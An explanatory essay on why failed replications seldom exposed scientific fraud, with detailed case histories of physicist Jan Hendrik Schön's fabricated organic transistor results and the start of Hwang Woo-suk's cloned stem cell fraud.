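# Why failed replications rarely exposed fabrication in major scientific fraud cases

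## Why replication was expected to catch fraud

In several of the best-known scientific frauds, other laboratories failed to repeat the published results and blamed their own technique, but these failures exposed almost nobody. Other evidence exposed both the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, whose transistors nobody else could make, and the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk, who claimed to have derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), a study of forty frauds, traced most detections to whistleblowers.

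Many scientists had expected that other researchers would fail to replicate a fabricated result, and that this failure would eventually expose whoever fabricated it.

### Replications, reruns and two kinds of fraud

A replication repeats a study with new measurements, or with a new implementation, to see whether the result appears again. Chemists replicate a study when they make a compound from its published recipe, and psychologists do so when they run a published experiment on new volunteers. A rerun only executes the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. It catches numbers that do not follow from the data, but it cannot show that the data came from an experiment. If an author typed invented figures into a spreadsheet and shared it with the code, the rerun would still match the paper exactly.

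In *Psychology's Woes and a Partial Cure* (2012), the memory researcher Henry Roediger distinguishes three types of replication by how closely they follow the original. A direct replication keeps the conditions, materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, a systematic replication deliberately changes some of them, and a conceptual replication looks for the same phenomenon by a different method. Only a failed direct replication counts against the original experiment, and even "direct" is a matter of degree, because nobody can test the same subjects again in the same state. The two sides in these disputes often disagree about how close is close enough. Roediger adds that a replication with the same number of subjects as the original will often miss a real effect, and he advises using at least 50% more.

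Fraud can also involve either fabrication or falsification. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." Falsification means altering real data, materials or records so that the report misrepresents what the researchers did. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, as Science Integrity Digest's *What is research misconduct part 3 fabrication* (2019) illustrates with the immunoblot, a picture of dark bands that shows whether an antibody has found its protein in a sample. Suppose a paper prints one blot for antibody A and then, in a later figure, what looks like the same blot for antibody B. Somebody ran an experiment, but whether the author relabelled a real image or invented a second experiment is partly a question of description. Either way,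 the paper misreports what happened in the laboratory, though its conclusion may still be true.

Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that an experiment needs and that the published method does not convey. Neuroscientists, for example, record the electrical activity of a single cell by pressing the tip of a very fine glass tube against the cell's membrane and applying gentle suction until the membrane seals to the glass. A newcomer may follow every line of the short written protocol for weeks without getting a usable seal, then start getting them after sitting beside someone who knows how much suction to apply.

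Anyone who has learned a technique that way has a ready and usually sensible explanation when a replication fails. That explanation also makes the failure hard to interpret. The sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenter's regress, which Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, describe as a quarrel over differences of skill or equipment. To decide whether a replication counts against a result, scientists need to know that the replicators did the experiment properly. The obvious sign that they did is getting the right result, but the right result is what is in dispute, so the reasoning is circular. Fields with standard equipment and explicit procedures have other ways to check competence, such as a control experiment whose outcome everybody accepts, which makes the circle easier to break. Where procedures are personal and unsettled, the problem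 can persist for years.

### The belief that science corrects itself

In 1981, Philip Handler, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, testified at congressional hearings on fraud in biomedical research. Representative Albert Gore had called the hearings after four cases at leading American centres made headlines the year before. *Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold, 1993) reports that Handler said the press had "grossly exaggerated" the problem. He argued that misconduct was no great worry even when it happened, because it occurred in an "effective, democratic, and self-correcting" system that made detection inevitable. *Scientific Responsibility and the Law* (Green, 1987) reports his inference that only a deranged mind would attempt fraud if exposure was certain. Handler also thought that falsified data need not concern society in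 general.

Green supplies the mechanism of correction that those remarks leave out when he discusses a 1984 booklet from Sigma Xi, the American scientific research society, which held that scientists may be fallible but science is self-correcting. If a paper is sound, other scientists should be able to repeat the work and get the same results, so their inability to do so signals an error by the author. Green's word "error" covers a contaminated reagent as well as an invented patient. The argument omits the step from "this result is wrong" to "this author lied", where most of the trouble in the actual cases arose.

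Replication was expected to catch fraud because peer review could not. A referee sees a manuscript and never visits the laboratory. Green quotes the Sigma Xi booklet, which says that a referee "is not a cop" and need only advise whether the reported results are important enough to publish. Supervisors are not much better placed to detect fraud. A journal editor, writing in The Scientist's *Fraud*, conceded that if a trainee changes a value or two in a spreadsheet, the head of the laboratory, the reviewers and the editors may see no sign of it. The editor reasoned that because replication is the final step of the scientific method, detection "should come at the time of attempted replication", though perhaps only after others had spent a great deal of money building on the fraud.

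An older version of the argument relies on deterrence. The sociologist Robert Merton believed that fraud was virtually absent from the history of science, and he gave replication much of the credit because the possibility of it kept researchers careful and honest. As Peterson and Panofsky summarise a 1977 argument by Harriet Zuckerman, also a sociologist, replication works because researchers anticipate it, and those who fear a public failure will publish only work that can survive replication. On this view, replication can be working even if it exposes few frauds, because the threat of it prevents them. But the threat deters only people who expect a failed replication to count against them, and a forger who has seen colleagues blame such failures on their own technique has less reason to expect that.

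The belief persisted thirty years after Handler's testimony, when the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel was found to have invented data on a large scale. In *Despite Occasional Scandals, Science Can Police Itself*, Kraut (2011), the executive director of the Association for Psychological Science, defended the system by pointing out that Stapel had been caught. He granted in the same column that the suspicions of colleagues and students had exposed Stapel, and that the reforms of research practice being discussed would not catch people like him red-handed. Science had policed itself in a sense, but through people who knew Stapel and whose evidence was not a failed experiment.

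Others thought that replication would have worked if journals had been willing to publish it. Roediger quotes a 2011 *Science* editorial by the social psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Lynne Cooper, who complained that studies repeating other people's findings, successfully or not, were "almost impossible to publish in top scientific journals." Roediger largely agreed about the remedy, and called replication the most obvious solution to psychology's troubles. But he wrote that it "would not directly solve" a case like Stapel's, because a man who can make up one set of data can make up several, and so can meet any demand that he replicate his own work. Roediger thought that prompt attempts by other people might have uncovered the misconduct much sooner.

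The fraud cases test the claim that replication might expose fabrication. Commentators continued to make stronger claims. Slate's *Is Science Broken?* (2017) describes a book chapter in which two scholars, Hilgard and Jamieson, urge journalists to present scandals as evidence that science corrects itself whenever a problem arises.

### The early dissent

Gold repeats a report by the science journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade that Gore and his colleagues reacted to Handler's testimony with visible amazement, then with anger at the senior scientists in front of them. The committee nonetheless decided to wait and see, and its oversight subcommittee did not hold a second set of hearings until eight years later.

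Broad and Wade published their own answer in their 1982 book, *Betrayers of the Truth*. They listed thirty-four known or suspected frauds, from the Greek astronomer Hipparchus to an immunologist in 1981, fifteen of them after 1970. They argued that what Green calls Handler's "conventional ideology of science" could not explain such a record. Scientists want to understand the world and to gain personal recognition, and for some, who need not be deranged, the desire for recognition is stronger.

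A list of discovered cases cannot show how common fraud is, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Critics of Broad and Wade's *Betrayers of the Truth* made this point. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books* in 1983, replied that some policemen are venal and some judges take bribes without being representative of their professions, and that nobody can know the number of dishonest scientists. Broad and Wade (1984) answered another hostile reviewer in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, claiming that about one new case a month had come to light since the book appeared.

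Broad and Wade's book also counts Newton, Mendel and Millikan among the offenders, arguing that each improved his data to persuade colleagues of a theory he was already sure of. Historians dispute some of these charges. But if even one is fair, it shows that replication cannot catch a scientist who improves data to support a correct theory, because anyone who repeats the work will confirm it. Replication would also miss a forger who invented results but correctly predicted how the experiment would turn out.

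Later work also found weaknesses in more ordinary steps of the argument, including the assumption that other laboratories will try to replicate a result. Peterson and Panofsky interviewed 60 members of the board of reviewing editors at *Science*, who said they rarely repeated a study merely to test it. "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it," a biochemist told them. The researchers repeated what they wanted to use, which Peterson and Panofsky call integrative as opposed to diagnostic replication. A laboratory swaps in whatever reagent it has, keeps the parts of the method that help its own project, and counts the attempt as a success if it works. When such an attempt fails, the substitutions alone could explain the failure in several innocent ways. The finding rests on eminent scientists' accounts of their own habits, but it agrees with what other people have observed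 about where failed attempts end up.

Most failed replications are never published. Roediger thought they should be hard to publish, because the replicator may have been sloppy, and that "we tried it once and didn't get it" is not enough. The psychologist Hal Pashler, who read a draft of Roediger's column, pointed out that most people who fail to repeat a result stop after one or two attempts. Often they are students looking for a thesis topic, for whom a string of null results is a poor start to a career. If journals publish only exhaustive failures, they will publish almost none, and each laboratory that fails will assume it is the only one. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) concluded more generally that correction does not happen by default, and that false findings stand unchallenged when no one tries to replicate them.

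### What a failed replication might contribute

Much of the disagreement over whether replication "catches" fraud comes from using that word for three very different things. A failed replication might raise suspicion, prompt someone to look for evidence, or supply the proof.

Raising suspicion is the least a failed replication could be expected to do. It requires only that someone who hears of the failure start to take dishonesty seriously as an explanation. Even that is not automatic, because honest results also fail to replicate. In the mid-1990s Roediger and his colleague Kathleen McDermott devised a new way to measure recognition memory. In their first experiment, with Air Force recruits, it showed a clear and statistically robust advantage over the standard method, and they presented the result at a conference in 1995. They then tried to repeat it with a new variable and with undergraduates,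 then with the exact original procedure, then at the Air Force base with more subjects than before, and several more times over the following years. They never found the effect again. An outside researcher who tried to build on the conference talk would have had the same experience as one working from a fabricated result.

Suspicion exposes fraud only if it leads someone to look for evidence, such as by comparing graphs across papers, asking for the raw data, requesting a sample, or writing to the author's employer. The outcome then depends on who failed to replicate the work and what they have access to. A colleague in the same building can open the notebooks, while a competitor abroad has only the published papers and whatever the author agrees to send. When a failed replication prompts a search that uncovers fraud, it deserves credit for starting the inquiry, even though the finding of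 fraud rests on other evidence. Classifying frauds by the evidence that proved them therefore tends to understate the role of replication.

The strong form of the self-correction claim requires replication to prove fraud, which is difficult more for logical reasons than for lack of effort. Fabrication and falsification are facts about what somebody did in a particular laboratory, while a replication is a new measurement made elsewhere that provides evidence about whether the reported effect exists. A result can be invented and still happen to be true, or be honestly reported and never appear again. Many careful failures can make it very probable that a claim is false and still leave open whether its author measured anything. To settle that question, an investigator needs the original notebooks, data files, specimens or witnesses. A test on the original laboratory's own samples is therefore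 an inspection rather than a replication, even when it uses the same instruments, because the samples are part of the record of what the author did.

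## Jan Hendrik Schön and the transistors nobody else could make

Schön joined Bell Labs, the New Jersey research laboratory of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, in 1998. Over the next four years he reported transistors, lasers and superconductors made from carbon-based materials that ordinarily conduct electricity badly or not at all. Physicists in the United States and abroad tried to make the same devices, some for as long as two years, and failed. Schön left almost no samples for anyone to inspect. Bell Labs opened a formal investigation only in May 2002, after colleagues noticed that papers about different experiments contained the same graph.

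Accounts of the case disagree about how much those failures mattered. According to EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*, other scientists' inability to replicate the findings raised suspicions and prompted the investigation. The science journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich came close to the opposite view in *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), her book about the fraud. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns*, takes her key claim to be that it is complacent to cite the affair as proof that science corrects itself.

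### What Schön claimed to have made

A field-effect transistor is a switch in which an electric field controls a current. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes the design Schön said he used. A thin crystal is coated with an insulator, usually aluminium oxide, and a metal electrode called the gate sits on top. A voltage on the gate repels charges of the same sign from the crystal's upper surface, leaving an excess of the opposite charge there. Two more electrodes, the source and the drain, drive a current through this charged layer. Changing the gate voltage changes how much charge collects in the layer, and so how well the crystal conducts.

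Every computer chip contains silicon transistors that work on this principle. Schön's crystals were organic, meaning they were made of carbon-based molecules, such as pentacene and tetracene. Reich explained their appeal to Kuper-Smith in the podcast interview *Eugenie Reich (Part 1)*: plastic electronics might one day bend like paper or go into fabric, and pure organic crystals offered a clean way to study how charge moves through such materials.

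Schön's more startling claims involved using the transistor to change the material itself. Physicists normally alter the number of mobile charges in a material by doping it, or adding a small amount of another substance. The transistor's gate could in principle do the same with a voltage alone. Schön reported that when he packed enough charge into the surface layer, several organic materials lost all electrical resistance and became superconductors. They included pentacene, a plastic called polythiophene, and crystals of carbon-60, the football-shaped molecule. He claimed to have removed electrons from carbon-60, which chemists had never managed, and to have found superconductivity in it at high temperatures. Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* gives the highest as 117 kelvin, or about −156 °C. He also reported a laser made from tetracene and, in late 2001, a transistor whose working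 part was a single molecule.

Farrar (2002), in *For whom the Bell tolls?*, counted 74 papers by Schön in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*. Schön had more than twenty co-authors, including Christian Kloc, a chemist who grew most of the crystals, and Bertram Batlogg, the senior physicist, who was well known for his work on superconductors. With few exceptions, though, Schön alone applied the crucial oxide layers, made the measurements and wrote the papers.

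Schön began by falsifying real data. Reich told Kuper-Smith that his early work at Bell Labs had not been good enough to publish, because his crystals contained too many impurities to show the behaviour his colleagues hoped for. She found that he had added a tail to data sets from this period to make the crystals seem purer than they were. By the time he was announcing superconductors, he had moved on to fabrication, and in her judgement he knew that he had never seen the effects he reported.

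### The oxide layer

Anyone who wanted to replicate the superconducting devices had to put aluminium oxide on an organic crystal without ruining either. Schön said he did this by sputtering. In a vacuum chamber, fast-moving ions strike a block of source material and knock atoms off it, and some of these atoms settle on the sample as a thin film. Sputtering is routine on hard materials like silicon. But an organic crystal is much softer, because only weak forces hold its molecules together, and the arriving particles can damage the surface through which the current has to flow.

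The film also had to survive an enormous voltage. The amount of charge that a gate can collect on each unit of the crystal's area follows from the standard formula for a capacitor:

n = ε₀ εᵣ E / e

Here n is the number of charges per unit area, E is the electric field across the oxide, εᵣ measures how strongly the oxide responds to a field, ε₀ is a physical constant and e is the charge of one electron. Schön's paper on polythiophene reported that superconductivity began at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ charges per square centimetre. If εᵣ is about 9, a typical value for aluminium oxide, the oxide must withstand a field of roughly 52 million volts per centimetre, or about five volts per nanometre of thickness. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) estimates up to 80 million volts per centimetre for the superconducting effects. Past a certain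 field, any insulator breaks down and conducts. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was trying to replicate the work, reached about 15 million volts per centimetre. By the same formula, that field gives less than a third of the charge the polythiophene result required.

Schön applied his oxide layers at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had taken his doctorate, so nobody at Bell Labs could watch. He had begun doing this while waiting for his American visa, and he said he kept using the same sputtering machine because he knew it well. Reich recalls him explaining that samples had broken in his luggage on the flight over. The machine gained a reputation among people who had never seen it, but Farrar found it unremarkable and said many laboratories had more sophisticated equipment.

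Because so many people asked how he did it, Schön described the technique in a preprint, a paper circulated before publication, and would-be replicators studied it closely. Most of the films it described broke down at fields around 23 million volts per centimetre, so films able to withstand 80 million would have been very rare. A physicist who took the preprint at face value would have expected to ruin a great many crystals before making one good device, so a long run of failures could not easily count against Schön.

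### The laboratories that tried

Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, tried to replicate the superconductivity reported in polythiophene, but his devices did not behave like the ones from Bell Labs. Twenty years later, he told Garisto (2022, *September 2002*) that after a few months "you start thinking, 'I'm a neophyte at this'", though he also found it really hard to see how anyone could get there. Both thoughts were reasonable, but his inexperience with the technique was enough to explain the trouble without questioning Schön's honesty.

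Ramirez had worked at Bell Labs and used a carbon-60 crystal grown there, so neither inexperience nor a poor crystal could easily explain his results. By the summer of 2002 his group had used the transistor arrangement to lower the crystal's resistance to a value consistent with a metal, and hoped to make it superconduct next. Physics Today reported in July that the group seemed to be "on the right track". This partial success did more for Schön's credibility than a complete failure would have, because it suggested that the same method, pushed a little further, would produce the effect. The group could also quantify how far its oxide fell short, and a gap between 15 and 23 million volts per centimetre looks like one that more engineering work might close.

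Arthur Hebard, a physicist at the University of Florida, also followed the claims closely. By September 2002, when the investigation was nearly over, he was wondering what the trick was. He told Salon for *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002) that the claims had "seemed so plausible" and "almost too good to be true."

Farrar's report on British physicists shows that a phrase like "other laboratories tried" can cover several kinds of reaction. John Singleton at Oxford asked for one of the Bell Labs devices to test but never got one. Richard Jones's department at Sheffield debated whether to attempt a replication, and Peter Beton at Nottingham took a different approach to the problem. Only Singleton's request could have shown directly whether the devices existed, and it did not depend on skill at sputtering.

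People inside Bell Labs fared little better. David Muller, an electron microscopist in the laboratory next door to Schön's, asked him for a sample and waited about two years. In a passage of Reich's book that Kuper-Smith reads out, Schön finally arrives on 14 May 2002 with several pieces of a glass slide on which he had deposited a metal electrode and a layer of aluminium oxide. The duplicated graphs had already come to light, and one of his superiors had apparently told him that replicating his results might be the only way to save himself. Reich calls the visit an act of desperation.

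Estimates of how many laboratories took part vary widely, and nobody seems to have made a proper count. Salon reported 100 laboratory groups in the United States and elsewhere. *Lessons from Schon* (2009), an announcement of extracts from Reich's book, mentions scientists "in at least a dozen labs" chasing the results and quotes Reich on "would-be replicators in dozens of labs". Salon's figure has no named source and covers groups "working on Schön's results", which would include Nottingham's alternative approach and anyone building on the claims without repeating them. It is best read as a measure of the field's interest. Reich interviewed 125 scientists and journal editors, so her dozen is the better minimum for serious replication attempts, and her "dozens" may well be closer to the total. The difference hardly matters here, since a dozen failed replications should have been enough to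 expose the fraud if such failures were going to expose it.

Salon reported that physicists had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to reproduce Schön's results, some of it from the US Department of Energy. Graduate students had based doctorates on his experiments, and some junior professors had tied their bids for tenure to them. According to Ball, the students and postdoctoral researchers tended to suffer the most damage to their self-esteem and careers, which left them in the weakest position to accuse a star at Bell Labs even though they had the most reason to complain.

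### Why the failures did Schön so little harm

According to Physics World, few groups had been able to reproduce Schön's work before the scandal broke, but many physicists took that as "evidence of the quality of the samples", of Schön's ingenuity and of Batlogg's experience. Physics Today's reporters found no team that had succeeded. Laurence Eaves, a physicist at Nottingham, told Farrar that many laboratories had the equipment, which was not very expensive, yet the Bell Labs group "seemed to have a magic touch". Ramirez had once credited Schön with "magic hands".

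Reich calls this the virtuoso defence. An ordinary singer who cannot reproduce an opera star's performance does not conclude that the star was miming. Similarly, a physicist at a smaller university could attribute a failed replication to Schön's better institution, supervisor and crystals, and perhaps his greater skill. Some of this was true. Ramirez told Physics Today that Bell Labs had spent several years assembling its expertise before the organic results appeared, and that Kloc was already working on very pure crystals in 1997. Kloc's crystals really were good, which made the oxide layers more credible, although he had no part in making the layers.

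Schön encouraged researchers who could not replicate his results by admitting, as Ball notes, that he was not always successful himself. This was clever, whether or not he meant it to be, because it made him sound candid and made failure seem normal in such a difficult experiment, even for the only person who appeared able to do it.

He also gave them advice. In Reich's account, when a group told him that it had tried certain settings and seen nothing, he would suggest others. If a second group had already told him that those failed too, he could warn the first group off them. Reich describes him as "a clearinghouse" for feedback on his own claims. Schön therefore knew more about the failures as a whole than anyone else, but he had the least reason to draw a conclusion from them. His advice also prolonged each attempt, because a group with new settings to try did not yet have a definite result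 to publish.

A forger can use criticism to make fabricated data more convincing. Theorists at Bell Labs told Schön what an effect ought to look like, and he produced data that looked like it. The historian of science David Kaiser, reviewing Reich's book for American Scientist (2009), found the same pattern in peer review. Referees asked whether Schön had checked for this or that effect, and he learned from their questions which results would satisfy a sceptic. Private objections from people who doubted him may also have helped him make the next paper harder to fault.

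Very little of the doubt reached print. Farrar wrote in July 2002 that concerns about the missing replications "had long gone unreported". Seven months earlier, Paul Solomon, a researcher at IBM, and some colleagues had written to *Nature* questioning the scientific reasoning in one of the papers. The journal replied that it did not disagree with his points and that a referee had raised similar ones. It declined to publish the letter because the referee thought it added little to the discussion. Solomon had not tried the experiment and did not allege fraud. Still, if the letter had been published, graduate students struggling with the experiments would have learned that researchers at a well-equipped company were puzzled too.

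Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch specialist in superconductivity, told Salon that he had raised objections to the paper as a referee, but it was published anyway. He said that referees new to a field do not want to be "the bad guy on the block", so they give authors the benefit of the doubt. Ball adds that some referees opened with a glowing recommendation and mentioned their serious doubts in passing, so editors missed the importance of those doubts.

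Some physicists thought patience was the correct policy. Richard Friend, a Cambridge professor and leading researcher on organic electronics, told Farrar that replication was the scientific community's best weapon against fraud. He also thought two years "an entirely reasonable length of time to suspend disbelief", since major breakthroughs can seldom be explained at once. Each view is sensible on its own, but together they give a forger two years to keep publishing, and Schön was publishing a paper every eight days.

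### Two papers with the same noise

The discovery began when Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo sought to patent their gentler way of making electrical contact with organic molecules. To show how their method differed from existing work, they consulted Schön's papers on molecular transistors and, according to *Lessons from Schon*, stumbled on duplicated data. They found the duplication by comparing documents, not through any problem with their own experiment.

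In April 2002 researchers at Bell Labs contacted Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, about two of Schön's papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Each showed how the current through a transistor changed as the voltage rose. The active layer of one device contained only one kind of molecule, and in the other Schön had supposedly diluted that molecule with others that do not conduct. When overlaid, the two curves had the same noise at both ends, down to each wiggle.

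Two similar devices might well give similar curves, but they will not give identical noise. Noise comes from random disturbances during each measurement, so even the same device measured twice will give two different patterns. If graphs of two experiments have identical noise, at least one of them does not show what its caption claims. A reader can reach that conclusion without a sputtering machine, and Schön could not answer it by talking about technique.

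A single matching pair could still be an innocent mistake. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and *Science* published a corrected one. But by then Sohn had brought in Paul McEuen of Cornell, who found a third match in a 2000 paper about a transistor made from a different material, pentacene. McEuen began enlarging and comparing graphs from across Schön's work, and he and Sohn found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the total to six papers. Schön was the lead author of all six and the only author they had in common. In May, McEuen and Sohn told the journals, Schön, Batlogg and the management of Bell Labs. Bell Labs soon appointed an outside physicist, Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to lead an investigating committee.

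Managers had received warnings before. Cherry Murray, the director of physical science research, later said that they knew of some problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Kaiser writes that the first serious inquiry began when a fellow specialist reading a graph noticed that the data followed a theoretical bell-shaped curve perfectly, without the scatter of real measurements.

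### What the Beasley committee could establish

Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, had to start by working out what the specific allegations were, because some had circulated in public and more kept arriving. They ended up with 24, involving 25 papers. They found misconduct in 16 and called six of the others troubling, though without compelling evidence of wrongdoing. (Kaiser's review speaks of 24 papers and 16 guilty ones, which confuses allegations with papers.)

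Most of the physical evidence was gone. Schön told the committee that he had deleted his primary data files because his old computer lacked the space. He also had no working devices left, and said they had been destroyed during measurement or transport, or thrown out. Even the machine in Konstanz no longer produced films with the breakdown strength he had reported, a problem that he had already admitted at a conference in April and that had by then lasted for months. The committee did have files that Bell Labs had recovered from early electronic drafts and slide presentations, with the numbers behind the graphs still embedded in them.

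In the polythiophene paper, Schön had plotted resistance against temperature for four charge densities. The committee took the data for the two highest densities, divided one set by 3.96, and found that it matched the other at every point except one. The two sets were supposed to be separate measurements, one of a superconductor and one of an ordinary conductor. Somebody had made one curve by multiplying the other by a constant, which left the pattern of noise intact.

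The statistics in the sputtering preprint were so smooth that the committee estimated Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to obtain them. Such precision is virtually unheard of in this kind of work. The breakdown voltages also closely followed a bell-shaped curve, although physicists expect a different distribution for the failure of thin films. In a third paper, on carbon-60, resistance dropped far more abruptly than it should in such a thin conducting layer, and most of the plotted curve came from an equation. Schön admitted replacing the data above the transition temperature, telling the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

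The committee did not judge whether the claimed effects were real, which it held was impossible without original data, devices or witnesses. It cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct but wondered whether Batlogg should have insisted on exceptionally thorough checks, given how much attention the results were bound to attract. Bell Labs fired Schön immediately. He conceded mistakes but maintained that he had observed the effects he reported.

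Even at this point, nobody had shown that the devices were impossible to make. Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon’s research coffin* (March 2003) reported that two independent efforts, by researchers at IBM and at Delft University of Technology, had failed to make working transistors from single layers of molecules. Those failures did appear in a journal, *Nano Letters*, but by then Schön had lost his job, and negative results about his work had become much easier to publish and interpret.

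### How much the failed replications contributed

Bell Labs had long known that others could not replicate Schön's work, but it convened the committee when outsiders presented it with matching graphs. The encyclopaedia version, in which failed replications prompted the investigation, therefore gets the order of events roughly right but the cause mostly wrong. In July 2002, Physics Today's reporter called the lack of confirming evidence "an entirely different matter from evidence of data tampering", and Beasley said that his committee would have to separate ordinary scientific criticism from claims of misconduct.

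But the failures affected how people received the graphs. Sohn told Salon that frustration over the missing replications "was hitting a crescendo" by the time she and McEuen acted. Dan Ralph, a colleague of McEuen's at Cornell, said that people there already had serious doubts about the science. A scientist close to the research told Farrar that staff inside Bell Labs had been asking for many months how Schön obtained his results, though they had little more than circumstantial evidence that anything was wrong. A physicist who already has doubts is more likely to spend a night comparing old figures. If a dozen laboratories had been making working devices, Schön's story about a mixed-up graph would have been much more believable, and McEuen might have had less reason to keep looking. That last part is conjecture, since nobody in these accounts says they decided to search because a replication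 had failed.

Failed replications also helped expose Schön in a less obvious way. People who could not make the oxide layer kept asking him for details, so he had to keep inventing them. The sputtering preprint existed because others wanted to know how he did it, and it became part of the evidence against him. Peer review had a similar effect. When a referee for *Nature* asked for data on more organic molecules, Schön duplicated a data set within the same paper. The referee was satisfied and the journal published it, but a less trusting reader could now find the duplicate. Reich's lesson for replicators is to press for details and get the answers in writing, because every further answer gives a liar another chance to contradict himself.

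The failed replications raised suspicion in some laboratories and probably helped the search once it had begun, but they did not prove what Schön had done. Reich goes further, saying that without the duplications he "would have not been detected as a fraud", and points out that many people had failed to replicate the work without finding him out. He might still have been caught eventually, because he was producing papers at an extraordinary rate in 2001, and someone who invents that much data is likely to make a mistake. But that mistake too would have been in the record, and somebody would have had to notice it.

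### If genuine devices had come first

Reich raises the more disturbing possibility that Schön might have been a little more careful and that, before anyone caught him, another laboratory might have made a real organic device that did roughly what he claimed. The physicist Myriam Sarachik (2009) takes this seriously in *Plastic Fantastic*, a review of the book. Researchers have since used different methods and materials to achieve a number of the results Schön claimed, she notes, and a forger in his position could have received the credit for a first discovery that somebody else had made.

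This is quite believable for the plainer claims. The University of Illinois' *High-performance, single-crystal plastic transistors reveal hidden behavior* describes a way to make transistors from single organic crystals without sputtering anything onto them. The researchers put the electrodes and the insulator on a piece of silicone rubber and laminated it onto the crystal. If such devices had appeared in 2001, many physicists would have taken them as confirmation that Schön had been right about organic transistors. They would have regarded his sputtering as a fussy technique that better methods had replaced, and the replicators who had failed would have looked even clumsier.

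Sarachik points out that some of Schön's superconducting devices required voltages beyond the breakdown limit and electric fields that reached further than the laws of electrostatics allow, so no advance in technique would have vindicated them. Working devices would also have produced measurements to compare with his. The laminated transistors showed that charge moves through the crystal more easily in some directions than in others, to a degree that nobody had seen before, and a forger working from existing theory might not have included an effect that was still undiscovered. But physicists had already spent two years explaining away much larger discrepancies between Schön's devices and their own.

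Reich's counterfactual therefore holds for part of the work. If Schön had stopped at a good organic transistor and never reused a curve, he could plausibly have been remembered as a pioneer with an unusually difficult method. He claimed too much for all of his work to be rescued, though a few confirmed results would have protected the rest for longer. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, wondered why anyone would fabricate spectacular results that others were sure to test. He considered that such a person might be a "true believer" who hoped to get the credit once somebody else confirmed them.

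## Hwang Woo-suk and the cloned human stem cells

Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, announced in February 2004 that his team had cloned a human embryo and grown stem cells from it. In May 2005 he announced eleven more sets of stem cells, all matched to patients. His team had fabricated the evidence for both claims.

*Rise and fall* (Cyranoski, 2006), a history of the affair for *Nature*'s news service, gives what became the usual account. When other laboratories did not replicate the work, people assumed that those laboratories lacked Hwang's supply of human eggs or his technicians' dexterity. This account makes the case sound more like Schön's than it was. At least a dozen laboratories had tried to make Schön's transistors, whereas hardly anyone outside Korea could attempt Hwang's experiment.

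### What Hwang claimed to have done

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old and can develop into any tissue in the body. Cell-nucleus transfer can make them with a chosen person's DNA, and the review *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes the first steps. A researcher removes the chromosomes from a mature, unfertilised egg, inserts a cell from the patient's body, such as a skin cell, and fuses the two. An electric pulse or a chemical starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. If all goes well, after about five days it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a small clump of cells inside. The researcher moves that clump to a dish and tries to keep it growing. If the cells keep dividing and can still turn into many kinds of tissue, they count as a stem cell line.

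Most eggs fail at some step. In their first paper, published in *Science*, Hwang's team reported 30 blastocysts and one stem cell line from 242 eggs (Tamkins, 2004, *Human embryos cloned*). The eggs came from 16 women (BioWorld, 2005).

The egg and the body cell behind that one line came from the same woman, so an innocent mistake was possible. An egg can start developing without a sperm or a transferred nucleus, a process called parthenogenesis, and the resulting embryo would also carry only that woman's DNA. Kiminobu Sugaya of the University of Central Florida raised this possibility in a comment reprinted in Fagan's *Science Retracts Stem Cell Papers, Fallout Continues*, and said he would have liked to see the experiment done with a man's cells. Hwang's team had briefly mentioned the possibility in the paper and presented DNA tests that, according to experts, made it less likely.

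The second *Science* paper seemed to remove the doubt. Hwang now claimed eleven lines from 185 eggs, matched to male and female patients, young and old. That is one line for every 17 eggs, a fourteenfold improvement in fifteen months. In an interview with Proto (2006), he put the figure at one line per ten eggs. Alan Trounson, a reproductive biologist at Monash University in Australia, told Cyranoski that the success rate was a shock, but the quality of the journal and the additional authors made the paper more credible.

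### How many laboratories tried to repeat it

One of the rivals best placed to test the first paper gave up. Advanced Cell Technology, a company in Massachusetts, was already trying to clone human embryos when Hwang made his announcement. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Stem-cell researchers vow to press on, despite fraud* (2006), Robert Lanza, a scientist at the company, said that it then lost its source of eggs and moved the money to other projects. Otherwise, he said, "we would have had a paper published by mid-2004." Lanza had an interest in saying this because his company had lost the race to publish first. In February 2004 he had also told BioWorld that the company could have published about a year earlier with enough resources. But if he was right about the eggs and the money, the fraud discouraged experiments that might have contradicted it.

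Alison Murdoch's group at Newcastle, in England, got further. In June 2005 it reported making a human blastocyst by nuclear transfer, using 36 eggs, but the blastocyst died before yielding any stem cells. This looked like a modest success that Hwang had already surpassed, so it gave people little reason to doubt him.

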